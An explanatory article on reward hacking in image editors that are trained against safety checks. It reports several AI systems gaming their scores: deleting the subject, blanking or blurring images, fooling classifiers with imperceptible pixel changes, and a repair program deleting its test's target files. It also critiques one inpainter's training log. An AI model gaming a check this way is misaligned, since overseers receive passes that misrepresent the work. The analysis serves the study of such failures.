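# Image edits that pass a safety check by deleting the subject or destroying the image

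## How an edit can pass a safety check without being a good edit

Many image editors and generators run alongside a second program, called the compliance check, that decides whether a picture breaks a content policy, such as a ban on nudity or graphic violence. The check gives each image a compliance score. For a batch of images, the score is the share that pass. Engineers use the score to train editors and to choose among their outputs.

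A photograph of a naked man standing in his kitchen will pass a safety check if the editor puts clothes on him, but also if the editor removes him or turns the whole frame grey. The man is the subject, meaning the person or thing the image is about, and a good repair keeps him. The grey frame is a degenerate solution, an output that satisfies the measured objective but fails the purpose behind it. Raising a measured reward through such outputs, instead of doing the intended task, is called reward hacking.

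### Generators, inpainters and checks

Most of the systems in question are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take an image, mix in some random noise, and have a neural network predict the noise they added. The loss is the squared error of that prediction,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tau,t)\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy image at noise level $t$, and $\tau$ the text describing the picture. To generate, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time, commonly over 20 to 50 passes, according to *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* (2024). Stable Diffusion, an open model that much of this research uses, does all this on a compressed version of the image (the "latent") and decodes it into pixels at the end.

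Inpainting generates new content inside a marked region (the mask) of an existing image. A Stable Diffusion inpainter has extra input channels for the mask and a copy of the image with the masked region cut out. It receives both at every pass so the new content can match its surroundings.

Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. It does not edit finished pictures. People who train a model further, whether for erasure or for editing, often keep a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model, to measure how much training has changed the model.

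The simplest compliance check is a classifier, a network that takes an image and returns a probability for each of a few labels, such as "safe", "nudity" and "violence". A detector searches for particular objects or body parts, and papers often report its output as a count. In one comparison of concept erasure methods in *VCE* (2025), nudity detections range from 190 to 506 across methods, and lower is better. A model judge is a general model that handles both images and text and is given a yes-or-no question about the image. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) scores the answer as $\log p(\text{Yes})-\log p(\text{No})$, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words. Each of these checks could be right about every image and still give a grey rectangle full marks, because the rectangle is safe, it contains no body parts, and the correct answer to "does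 this image show nudity?" is "no".

A compliance score can serve as a training reward. The generator produces images, the check scores them, and an update makes high-scoring images more likely. *ForceForget* (2026) uses such a reward, giving a positive weight to a classifier's "Neutral" score and a negative weight to its "Porn" score. A program can also use the compliance score to choose among finished images. In this procedure, known as best-of-n, it generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

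Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, is still optimisation, even though it never changes the model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists it among the methods that exploit an imperfect score. Suppose 5% of an editor's outputs are degenerate and these always score highest. If the program keeps the highest-scoring of five outputs, 23% of its results are degenerate, and with fifty outputs the share rises to 92%.

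### The objective leaves out the original

Write $x$ for the source image, $x'$ for the edited one, and $C(x')$ for the compliance score, between 0 and 1. If the only objective is

$$\max_{x'}\; C(x'),$$

then $x$ appears nowhere in it. Assume a perfect check, which gives 1 to every image without forbidden content. The best answers are then the set of all such images, and it is the same set whatever photograph the user submitted. A picture of a mountain lake is an optimal edit of the man in the kitchen. It is also an optimal edit of a knife fight. An editor that ignored its input and returned the lake every time would reach the maximum.

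Whether an edit is what people want depends on both the original and the edited image. *SafetyPairs* (2025), which builds pairs of unsafe and safe pictures, offers a workable definition of the goal as a minimal change that flips the image's safety label. Its pipeline also checks the edit itself, and in one case it rejected an output because the editing model had needlessly altered a flag. That rejection concerned preservation, which is how much of the content that did not need to change remains after the edit.

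Wang and colleagues describe this problem generally as a proxy gap, $\Delta = r^{\star}-\tilde r$, where $r^{\star}$ is the true objective and $\tilde r$ is the measured stand-in, or proxy. Because the proxy reduces a complex aim to one number, very different outputs get the same score, and they call a group of such outputs an equivalence class. A perfect compliance check puts every output without forbidden content into one enormous equivalence class.

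A perfect check scores the careful repair and the lake equally, so it gives the editor no reason to prefer either. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses the example of a robot that cleans some of the rooms in a house. In that example, the proxy is hackable exactly when it ranks two sets of rooms one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. By that standard, a perfect check is harmless in itself, because it only produces ties. Real checks rarely tie, because they return graded confidence. A careful repair still shows a person, with skin and a body outline, so it probably sits closer to the decision boundary than a lake does. If it scores even slightly lower, the check ranks the lake above the better edit.

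### What degenerate solutions look like

The tidiest way for a bad edit to pass a safety check is to delete the subject. If the editor removes a man from a kitchen and fills the gap with cupboards, the result may be a perfectly good photograph of a kitchen. Dandapanthula and Boffi produced a deletion using a reward unrelated to people or policy. While each image was forming, they steered the generator to make a circle at the top right brighter relative to the rest of the frame. Plain steering removed a welder from the picture. A version that damped the reward at the right moments scored high and kept the welder, which shows that the deletion came from how the steering applied the reward and was not required by the reward itself.

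Destroying the image leaves little more than blur, noise or a flat colour. In the same experiments, a reward for blueness produced a flat blue image without the artist or the candles that belonged in it. *MIRA* (2025) shows a similar failure in an earlier method that was given a brightness reward and a prompt for a black animal. After 50 optimisation steps, it returned an overly white, unrealistic image. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, rewarded a generator for predicting noise that they had added to its own outputs. When they trained on every denoising step, it collapsed to "blank or textureless images", on which the noise is trivial to predict. Training on only the last 60% of the steps prevented the collapse.

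A learned reward can also rise while the images get worse. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trained against a fixed reward model produced blurry output from around step 15, showed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100, while the reward climbed rapidly. None of these rewards was a compliance check, so the examples show how readily image models learn to destroy images, not how often safety training causes it. Safety training has caused it in at least one case. In *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026), an inpainter trained on safety labels produced uniform blue patches, then smudging.

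Replacement swaps the photograph for an unrelated, harmless scene, like the lake. In the extreme case, the editor returns the same safe picture for every input. Wang and colleagues describe a milder version, called mode collapse, in which strong optimisation narrows a generator's output to a few high-scoring patterns.

Finally, an edit can change pixels in a way that fools the classifier while people still see the violation. A classifier's score is a smooth function of the pixels, so anyone who can compute its gradient, or slope, can change thousands of pixels by invisible amounts to lower the "nudity" probability. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports a hypothesis from earlier work that training methods that use the reward's gradient directly are more prone to hacking than methods that use only the score.

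The check is wrong only for the pixel trick. After deletion, destruction or replacement, it correctly finds nothing forbidden in the image. A more accurate classifier would therefore help against the pixel trick but not against the grey frame.

The opposite failure is to return the input unchanged. A model gains nothing from this when compliance is the only objective, because an image that still contains the violation scores badly. It can gain from copying once the designer also rewards preservation, because a copy preserves the input perfectly.

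### Five candidates for one photograph

The numbers below are invented. An editor has produced five versions of the kitchen photograph, and a compliance check has scored each one. The preservation scores are what a careful human might give, and the compliance check has no access to them.

| Candidate | Compliance score | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Blank grey frame | 0.999 | 0.00 |
| Mountain lake | 0.995 | 0.05 |
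| Kitchen with the man removed | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Man still naked, pixels altered to fool the classifier | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Man carefully re-clothed | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The only good edit, the re-clothed man, has the lowest safety score of the five. A program that keeps the highest-scoring edit returns the grey frame instead. A pass mark of 0.9 doesn't solve the problem, because all five edits pass and the program might as well choose among them at random.

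Training with GRPO, a common method, makes the problem worse. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and each image's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the five candidates formed such a group, the average would be 0.973 and the standard deviation 0.025. The grey frame would get a credit of about +1.0, the lake +0.9, the empty kitchen +0.3, the pixel trick −0.5 and the re-clothed man −1.7. The re-clothed man is the right answer, and his reward is only about 0.07 below the grey frame's, but training would steer the generator away from him more strongly than it would steer it towards or away from any other image. Wang and colleagues warn that group normalisation can magnify negligible differences in score.

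Adding preservation to the objective only partly solves the problem. If candidates are ranked by $C + wP$, where $P$ is preservation and $w$ is its weight, then at $w=1$ the re-clothed man scores 1.78, higher than the empty kitchen (1.58), the lake and the grey frame. The pixel trick still scores higher than the re-clothed man at every weight, because it has both higher compliance and higher preservation. An untouched copy, with a compliance score of, say, 0.03 and preservation of 1, also scores higher than the re-clothed man once $w$ exceeds 6.

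Hong and colleagues tested whether existing reward models preferred sound images to flawed ones, using 202 pairs of generated images in which one image was sound and the other had visible structural flaws. An object detector used as a scorer gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A popular model of human preference scored the flawed image higher in 94. These figures do not carry over to compliance checks, because the scorers measure quality and prompt match. But any scorer that detects only whether a thing is present would be expected to produce ties.

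### Why removal is the cheap way out

This pattern predates image generators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that met a goal as written but not as intended. Two of the cases involve automatic program repair, in which an algorithm creates variants of a buggy program and breeds new ones from those that do best on a set of tests.

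In one case, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a repair system called GenProg a faulty sorting program. The tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, and an empty list has nothing out of order. In the other case, the tests compared a program's output with target output stored in text files. After several generations, perfect scores suddenly appeared. One of the evolved programs had deleted the target files, and with no files to compare against, the test function gave perfect scores to that program and its peers.

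The empty list is similar to the grey frame, because the verdict "not out of order" was true of it but useless. Deleting the target files is more like the pixel trick, because it made the test return a false verdict.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical version of the same problem, in which a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes closes its eyes. The robot, the sorter and the image editor are all judged by a test of the form "contains no X". If the check is accurate, removing content can never make an image fail such a test, but putting something new in its place might. Removal also requires no knowledge of what belonged there. To dress the man, an editor has to get the light, the fabric and his posture right, and there are far more ways to remove him than to do that well.

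The best numbers on this come from software. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published repairs of GenProg, an automatic patch generator. Of the 110 patches that actually passed their tests, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2. They then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and 3 of those defects had correct patches.

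When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, with added tests that exposed the bad patches, it produced no patches at all. They suggest that the correct repairs may not have been among the changes GenProg could make, or that its search was too weak to find them. The parallel with image editing is loose, since image generators can draw clothes, but a better test can block the shortcut without making the real repair reachable.

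A penalty for straying from the reference model helps against some removals more than others. In the standard formulation, which Dandapanthula and Boffi set out, the ideal result of optimising a reward $r$ under such a penalty is

$$\tilde\rho(x)\propto\rho(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the reference model's own distribution over images and $\lambda$ sets how hard the reward pulls. Take $\lambda=10$ and the invented scores above. The grey frame gains on the re-clothed man by a factor of about 2, which matters little if the reference model almost never draws grey frames. The empty kitchen gains by a factor of only 1.6, but kitchens without people in them are ordinary pictures, and the reference model may well prefer one to begin with. So the penalty should do more against destruction than against deletion. Real steering is also rougher than the formula. In a simple case that Dandapanthula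 and Boffi solve exactly, the usual approximation shrinks the variety of the outputs far too much, leaving 14% of the original variance at a setting where the formula would leave 33%.

### Measuring what survived

Designers therefore add a guardrail metric, a second measure of preservation or quality that an edit must also satisfy. The metric is a gate if failing it rules out the edit regardless of its other scores. Three measures are common, and none measures preservation directly.

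CLIP score is the similarity between an image and a text. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, turns each into a list of numbers (a vector), and the score depends on the angle between the two. In the version from *CLIPScore* (2021), the formula is

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max(\cos(\mathbf c,\mathbf v),\,0),$$

with $\mathbf c$ for the caption and $\mathbf v$ for the image. Papers on image generation often give the cosine times 100 instead, so 0.75 in one paper and 30 in another can describe the same match. A grey frame should score badly against "a man in a kitchen", and the lake should too. But the score covers only what the text mentions. If the caption is "a bright modern kitchen", deleting the man costs nothing. If the caption is the prompt that asked for nudity, a successful repair may lower the score.

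LPIPS compares two images by running both through a neural network and adding up the differences between the network's internal features, position by position. Zero means no difference, and the score is meant to track how different two images look to a person. It detects blur, blank patches and replaced scenes well, but it doesn't distinguish changes that were needed from changes that weren't. Dressing the man alters a large area and raises the score a lot, deleting a small figure in the distance raises it very little, and an untouched copy gets a perfect zero. *SafeEditor* (2025) reports CLIP score and LPIPS together as evidence that its safety edits were faithful and small. The pairing is sensible because CLIP score measures how well an image's content matches a caption, while LPIPS measures how much the image changed.

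FID compares two sets of images. It passes every image in both sets through a network, summarises each set's features by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better, and the score will rise if a generator starts producing many blank or blurred frames or loses its variety. But FID doesn't measure the quality of any single edit. If an editor took a thousand harmless photographs and gave each user someone else's, the set of images would be unchanged and the FID would be zero.

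## An inpainter that learned blue patches, then blur, then clothing

GuardPaint repairs unsafe pictures while an image generator is still forming them. Its compliance check, a network called the auditor, tests the unfinished picture for nudity or violence and marks any region responsible. An inpainter then fills that region with something else. GuardPaint runs further tests on several fills before it uses one, but that only helps if the inpainter can produce a decent repair.

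Dhoot and colleagues published an unusually frank log of how they trained the inpainter. It learned to paint flat blue patches, then to blur, and finally, by their account, to paint clothes. The log is good evidence that a model can easily learn these shortcuts, but their explanation of how the model stopped using them is weaker, and several of their published formulas would not have the effects they describe.

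### A reward for getting the picture wrong

The inpainter began as the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each training image had a mask and a label of safe, nudity or violence. Dhoot and colleagues compressed every image to its latent $z_0$ before training began. At every step, the training program mixed noise into a latent to get $z_t$ and passed the result to two networks, the model in training ($\theta$) and a frozen reference model. Both predicted the noise, and removing the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ gave an estimate of the clean latent,

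$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 for a clean image towards 0 for pure noise. The program then measured the squared error of each estimate inside the mask $m$:

$$\ell=\frac{\sum(1+0.5\,m)\,(\hat z_0-z_0)^2\,m}{\sum m}.$$

The reward is the reference model's error minus the trained model's error,

$$g=\ell_{\text{ref}}-\ell_\theta.$$

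Suppose the reference has an error of 0.30 on some image. Then $g$ is +0.05 if the trained model's error is 0.25 and −0.40 if its error is 0.70. Training pushes $g$ up on safe images and down on unsafe ones, so it rewards the model for failing to reproduce a naked man in a photograph.

The auditor supplies labels and masks but doesn't score anything the model paints during training, so the model couldn't have learned to fool it. The weakness is in the rule that the model should be wrong about unsafe pictures, because there are many ways to be wrong. A latent here has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and $g$ depends only on how far the estimate is from the original ones, so a shirt, a smear and a blue rectangle that are equally far from the naked body get the same reward. The safe images in each batch teach the model to reproduce safe pictures, but they don't show what should replace a naked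 body.

The reward also ignores whether the fill matches its surroundings, although Dhoot and colleagues say the factor $(1+0.5\,m)$ keeps some attention on the context around the mask. The formula multiplies everything by $m$, so pixels outside the mask contribute nothing, and inside a 0-or-1 mask the factor is a constant 1.5.

The same difficulty had already come up in concept erasure. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) consider a generator trained not to produce a picture of a naked woman in a forest. Nothing marks nudity as the part to forget, so the generator may also forget how to draw women and forests. They therefore pair the unsafe picture with a second one of the same scene without the nudity. They make the second picture by adding noise to the first and having the generator denoise it while steering away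 from "naked" and, where possible, towards "dressed". The two pictures then differ in little except the nudity, so training can target that difference.

Pushing away from bad images can also damage good ones. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output and rewards the model for widening the gap between its errors on the two. In their run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap widened as intended, but the error rose on both images. The model was getting worse at the preferred pictures and even worse at the rejected ones. Their fix shrinks the rejected image's gradient whenever it would drag the preferred image along. If $\nabla\mathcal L^w$ and $\nabla\mathcal L^l$ are the gradients for the preferred and rejected images, the rejected one gets a weight of at most

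$$\lambda=\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal L^w\|^2}{\nabla\mathcal L^w\cdot\nabla\mathcal L^l}$$

when the two gradients point in similar directions. To first order, a step then can't raise the error on the preferred image. GuardPaint's reward training doesn't match each unsafe image with a safe one, so the fix doesn't carry over directly.

### Blue patches

Pairs are expensive to collect, so Dhoot and colleagues wanted to avoid them. They first chose KTO, which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each output. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues designed it for language models in *KTO* (2024). It is named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. That asymmetry seemed to suit a safety tool, where letting a violation through is worse than altering a harmless picture.

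*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) had already adapted KTO to image generators. Li and colleagues used 237,530 images that people had preferred at least once and 690,538 that nobody had, and reported that training directly on such labels avoids reward hacking. GuardPaint's results suggest that this depends on the data. Each rejected image in Li and colleagues' set had lost a comparison with another image made from the same prompt, so the preferred images were probably examples of better output for those prompts. GuardPaint's unsafe images had no preferred counterparts at this stage.

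In the first KTO run, the model painted uniform blue patches inside the mask, and the image outside the mask deteriorated too. Dhoot and colleagues describe this as leaving the image manifold, the set of latents that decode to natural-looking pictures. The aim they state for the loss would reward a blue patch, because it is a very inaccurate guess at what the naked body looked like.

The loss they print, however, has the opposite aim. It is

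$$w\,\bigl[1-\sigma\bigl(s\,\beta\,(g'-\delta)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad g'=\ell_\theta-\ell_{\text{ref}},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, $s$ is +1 for safe images and −1 for unsafe ones, and $\beta=7$. The weight $w$ is 1 for safe images, 5 for nudity and 12 for violence. The baseline $\delta$ is a running average of $g'$ over safe images. Here the trained model's error comes first, so $g'$ is the negative of $g$. Lowering this loss makes the model worse at safe pictures and better at unsafe ones. A misprint is the likeliest explanation. If the code had the same sign, the early runs trained the model backwards and are poor evidence about KTO. The blue patches would make some sense either way, because both versions give credit for large errors on one class of image.

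Another early symptom was that the scores for safe and unsafe images, the $\sigma$ term in the loss, both stayed near 0.500 through step 500. Dhoot and colleagues blame noise, since the difference between the classes was around 0.01 while random noise moved the error by around 0.1. Noise may be part of the cause, but $\sigma(7\times0.01)$ is 0.517, so with $\beta=7$ a difference of 0.01 would barely have shown up even without noise.

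They next tried updating the reference model every few steps, hoping to keep the trained model near natural images, but training became less stable. Errors in the trained model passed into the reference, which then steered training towards more of the same errors. KTO's loss probably contributed too. It flattens out once the model is far enough from its reference, so the pressure to move further fades, but each update resets that distance to zero and restores the pressure.

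*TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that errors from noisy labels can build up in a similar way when DPO training updates its reference every round. *PrefPI* (2026) also replaces the reference each round, for a model that generates trajectories of behaviour, but reports much steadier training after adding several other safeguards.

### Smudged hands and feet

To hold the picture together, Dhoot and colleagues added two losses. The reconstruction loss penalises errors outside the mask, where nothing needs to change. In its final form it is

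$$\mathcal L_{\text{recon}}=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,\|(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)\odot(1-m)\|_i^2}{\sum_i r_i},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ the model's prediction of it, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position, which removes the masked region. The weight $r_i$ is 200 for safe images and 0 for unsafe ones. The 200 looks severe but cancels out, because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, leaving a plain average over the safe images. Setting the other weight to zero means the loss does nothing on the images that actually need repair. Their reason is that it might otherwise resist the change they want.

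The identity loss penalises the distance between the trained model's estimate and the reference model's, across the whole picture. In an early form it was simply

$$\|\hat z_0^{\theta}-\hat z_0^{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

With both losses in place, training stayed closer to natural images, but the model started to smudge hands, feet and other outlying body parts inside the mask. A smudge moves the estimate away from the unsafe original without moving it far from the reference. Dhoot and colleagues put the smudged estimate's squared distance from the reference, the identity gap, at about 0.01 to 0.03. That was enough to visibly ruin the picture, but the early penalty for it was small.

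They tried other changes before abandoning KTO. The machine-written captions were often descriptive without being explicit, so the reference didn't always paint something unsafe. To address this, they measured error against the true noise instead of against the reference, but the results were similar. They also suspected that the model was reacting to explicit words in the prompt rather than to the picture, so they blanked the prompt for 30% of examples. They kept this change in the final version but reduced the share to 10%.

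Blur is sometimes deliberate in this field. Park and colleagues describe SafeGen, a system developed at about the same time as theirs, which trains a generator to produce blurred versions of unsafe images. They warn that training on blurred pictures can harm the generator's other abilities. Dhoot and colleagues list blurred faces, along with clothing, as content that a refusal might need to paint, but the smudges counted as a failure because they appeared in place of the repair.

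### Showing the model good repairs first

Before any reward training, Dhoot and colleagues trained the inpainter on about 2,000 finished repairs, half for nudity and half for violence. This was probably the countermeasure that mattered most. To make each repair, the auditor masked the violation in an unsafe image. One model captioned the image, a second rewrote the caption to be harmless, and the inpainter filled the mask using the harmless caption. Dhoot and colleagues describe these repairs as human-approved.

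The inpainter then learned to produce these fills from the original, unsafe prompt, since that is the prompt it receives in use. It had made the training examples itself, so it could evidently already produce acceptable fills when a prompt asked for them, but it had to learn to produce them when the prompt asked for something else.

This supervised stage uses the ordinary denoising loss, with the weight

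$$w(t)=\frac{\min(\text{SNR}(t),\,5)}{\text{SNR}(t)},$$

where SNR is the ratio of image to noise at each noise level. Dhoot and colleagues say that it shifts training towards nearly clean images, where details like clothing take shape. The formula does the reverse. At an SNR of 1 the weight is 1, and at an SNR of 50, a much cleaner image, it is 0.1. The supervised stage seems to have worked anyway.

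In another failure, the model ignored the mask and covered the whole image with a uniform texture. The researchers had been training small sets of added weights while leaving the original network unchanged. In response, they also added such weights to the input layer, which reads the mask, from the supervised stage onwards.

Supervised training isn't always necessary before this kind of method. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that language models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with supervised training first. GuardPaint apparently did need it. When Dhoot and colleagues skipped it and started reward training from the ordinary inpainter, the model went straight to smudging and never recovered.

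### From KTO to BCO

For the reward training itself, they replaced KTO with Binary Classifier Optimisation (BCO), which Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, also built for text models. BCO treats the reward as the score of a classifier that should give 1 to good outputs and 0 to bad ones. Jung and colleagues prove that the classifier's loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, so lowering it also pushes DPO's loss down, without any need for pairs. GuardPaint's version is

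$$w\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-s\,\beta\,(g-\delta)}\right),\qquad \beta=50.$$

The signs are correct this time, so lowering the loss raises $g$ on safe images and lowers it on unsafe ones. The baseline $\delta$ is now a running estimate of the midpoint between the two classes' average rewards, limited to the range −0.03 to +0.03.

Jung and colleagues also reweight the bad examples when good and bad ones come from different kinds of prompts. GuardPaint's loss omits this reweighting, although prompts for nude or violent pictures surely differ from prompts for harmless ones. The omission may have contributed to the model's reliance on explicit words, which the blanked prompts were meant to fix.

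The new loss, BCO, pushes harder than KTO's on examples that the model gets badly wrong. Dhoot and colleagues argue instead that it keeps pushing on examples the model already handles well, whereas KTO's goes flat, but both losses are nearly flat there. Let $x$ be how far an example lies on the right side of the boundary, multiplied by $\beta$. At $x=5$, a comfortably correct example, both losses have a slope of about 0.007. At $x=-5$, a badly wrong one, KTO's slope is still 0.007, but BCO's is 0.99.

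Whether that helps depends on the task. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that ignoring very wrong examples can protect KTO from mislabelled data. When they made the same change of loss in a language model, its scores fell by 9.4 points on a reasoning test and 11.0 on a maths test. GuardPaint reportedly improved with BCO, but the improvement can't be credited to BCO alone because $\beta$ went from 7 to 50 at the same time, and the baseline and the identity loss also changed.

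They made one more change because the inpainter takes many denoising steps when it is used, while the reward is computed from a single estimate. At every tenth update, the program runs nine denoising steps, adds noise again at about a tenth of the original level, and applies the BCO loss a second time. These updates weight the two losses equally.

### What the hinge costs

The final identity loss is what Dhoot and colleagues call a quadratic hinge. For each image, it takes the identity gap, subtracts 0.02 and squares the result, and it charges nothing if the gap is below 0.02:

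$$\ell_{\text{id}}=\max\!\left(\|\hat z_0^{\theta}-\hat z_0^{\text{ref}}\|^2-0.02,\;0\right)^2.$$

They multiply this by 30 for safe images and by 5 for unsafe ones, where the model needs some freedom to depart from the reference. This is meant to let it paint fabric and background freely while strongly discouraging large distortions.

| Gap | Early linear penalty | Hinge | Hinge × 5, as for an unsafe image |
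|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.000225 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0009 | 0.0045 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0064 | 0.032 |

Doubling the gap from 0.05 to 0.10 multiplies the hinge penalty by about seven, as they point out. But the penalty is tiny throughout. Without the weights, it stays below the linear penalty until the gap passes 1.04. They don't give the linear version's weight, so a direct comparison is uncertain, but nothing in the formula supports their description of smudging as "prohibitively expensive".

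Part of the smudging costs nothing at all. Their estimate for smudges is a gap of 0.01 to 0.03, and everything in the lower half of that range is free. Their failure log gives a slightly higher figure of about 0.035, at which an unsafe image pays 0.0011. The full training objective is

$$\mathcal L=4\,\mathcal L_{\text{BCO}}+\mathcal L_{\text{recon}}+\mathcal L_{\text{id}},$$

and a nudity example exactly on the classifier's boundary contributes about 4 × 5 × 0.69 = 14 to it through the BCO term. That's more than ten thousand times the charge for the smudge.

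A fixed threshold also has a different effect at different noise levels. From the formula for $\hat z_0$, the gap equals the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions multiplied by $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$. That factor is 9 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.1 and 0.11 when it is 0.9, so the same difference in noise predictions produces a gap 81 times as large in the noisier image. The hinge is probably most lenient on nearly clean images, where the model determines fine detail, including blur.

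The hinge may not have been new. For the KTO runs, Dhoot and colleagues give a squared hinge with the same threshold of 0.02, applied to the average gap of the whole batch. If that formula is right, they switched from one penalty per batch to one per image.

The per-image version could still have helped. If one image in a batch of sixteen has a gap of 0.20 and the others have gaps of 0.005, the average is about 0.017. The batch version applies no penalty at that average, while the per-image version penalizes the bad image.

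### Clothing by step 2000

The final run started from the supervised model. Each batch held eight safe images, four images with nudity, and four images with violence. Dhoot and colleagues divide the run into three phases and track it with two measures. The first is a score between 0 and 1 for how firmly the images of a class lie on the right side of the boundary. The second is a separation measure, $\Delta N$, which is the difference in reconstruction error on unsafe images between the trained model and the reference.

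During the first 1,000 steps, the model drew on its supervised training and the separation measure rose to 0.222. Then it started smudging. At step 1,000 the score was 0.772 for unsafe images and 0.668 for safe ones. Dhoot and colleagues take this reversal as a sign of smudging, which is plausible because spoiling unsafe images is easier than reproducing safe ones better than the reference does. But we can't tell from the scores alone how the model was spoiling the unsafe images.

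Between steps 1000 and 1500, the identity gap crossed 0.02 and the hinge took effect. The two scores became equal for a while, and the separation measure stalled.

The model reportedly began painting clothing after step 1500. By step 2000, the score for safe images had reached 0.918 and the separation measure 0.403. The best version came between steps 2000 and 2500, and separation declined slightly after step 3000.

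The rise from 0.222 to 0.403 means that the model's edits had moved further from the unsafe originals. A blue rectangle could do that too, so the rise doesn't show that the model painted clothes. The evidence for clothing is the finished pictures printed in the paper, which show covered figures in intact scenes. Dhoot and colleagues don't report how often the inpainter painted clothes, smudged or did something else.

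### Why clothing?

Dhoot and colleagues say that their losses ruled out everything except clothing, which they call the "unique solution". They don't report runs that remove one loss at a time, the usual test of such a claim. Their log also contains evidence against it, because the run that skipped the supervised stage got stuck at smudging. If that run used the same losses, and they mention no other difference, then the losses don't rule out smudging.

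One of the safeguards can't have worked as printed. To stop the model from earning ever more credit by wrecking unsafe images, they cap the reward on those images:

$$g\leftarrow\min\bigl(g,\;1.5\,|\bar g_{\text{unsafe}}|\bigr),$$

where $\bar g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average reward over the unsafe images in the batch. But wrecking an image makes $g$ very negative. If $g$ is −2, the smaller of −2 and any positive number is still −2, and the cap changes nothing. It takes effect only when $g$ is positive, that is, when the model reproduces an unsafe picture better than the reference does. There it does harm, because it replaces the reward with a constant and removes the pressure to correct the mistake.

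*PrefPI* addresses the same problem with a cap that has the right sign. Without the cap, its objective could improve through larger errors on rejected samples without any progress on preferred ones. *PrefPI* measures the increase in error on a rejected sample, $\Delta=\ell_\theta-\ell_{\text{ref}}$, and uses $\min(\Delta,\,0.02)$ in the objective, so increases beyond 0.02 bring no further improvement. It also adds a penalty for exceeding that level. GuardPaint's cap would have the right sign too if $g$ still had the sign it had in the KTO runs, so the formula may be left over from them.

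Another explanation fits the numbers at least as well, though nobody has tested it. While the BCO loss is steep, it outweighs the small identity penalty, and the model lowers the loss in the easiest way, by smudging. Once unsafe images are far enough from the boundary, the slope nearly vanishes. With $\beta=50$, an image whose reward is 0.4 below the baseline has a BCO slope of about two billionths of its maximum. In the final run, most examples reached this flat region at around step 1500, just when clothing reportedly appeared, and 96.9% were there by step 2000. From then on, weak influences such as the pull towards the reference model could determine what filled the mask.

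The effect of that pull depends on what the reference paints. If the reference is a frozen copy of the supervised model, it already tends to paint clothing, so staying close to it means painting clothes. Dhoot and colleagues do start BCO from the supervised model, but they also describe the reference as one that produces unsafe content. In that case, covering a naked body should take the model far from the reference, and it is hard to see why clothing would keep the gap below 0.02, as they say it does.

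Adding clothing also can't repair every unsafe image. Half of the 2,000 supervised repairs and half of the unsafe images in every batch involved violence, and clothing doesn't remove a weapon or a pool of blood. Dhoot and colleagues don't say what the model learned to paint in violent images, or whether it went through the same phases.

The supervised stage is the best-supported explanation for the good outcome. Without it, the model reportedly never got past smudging, though that result comes from a single comparison without published figures. The most useful missing figure is how often the supervised model painted clothes before the BCO stage, since that would show what the reward training added.

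Dhoot and colleagues could also have used the repairs more directly. They avoided DPO because it needs pairs, but each of their supervised examples contains an unsafe image and an approved safe version of it, which is the kind of pair that Park and colleagues' method trains on.

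## Accepting a repair only if it passes separate quality and fidelity tests

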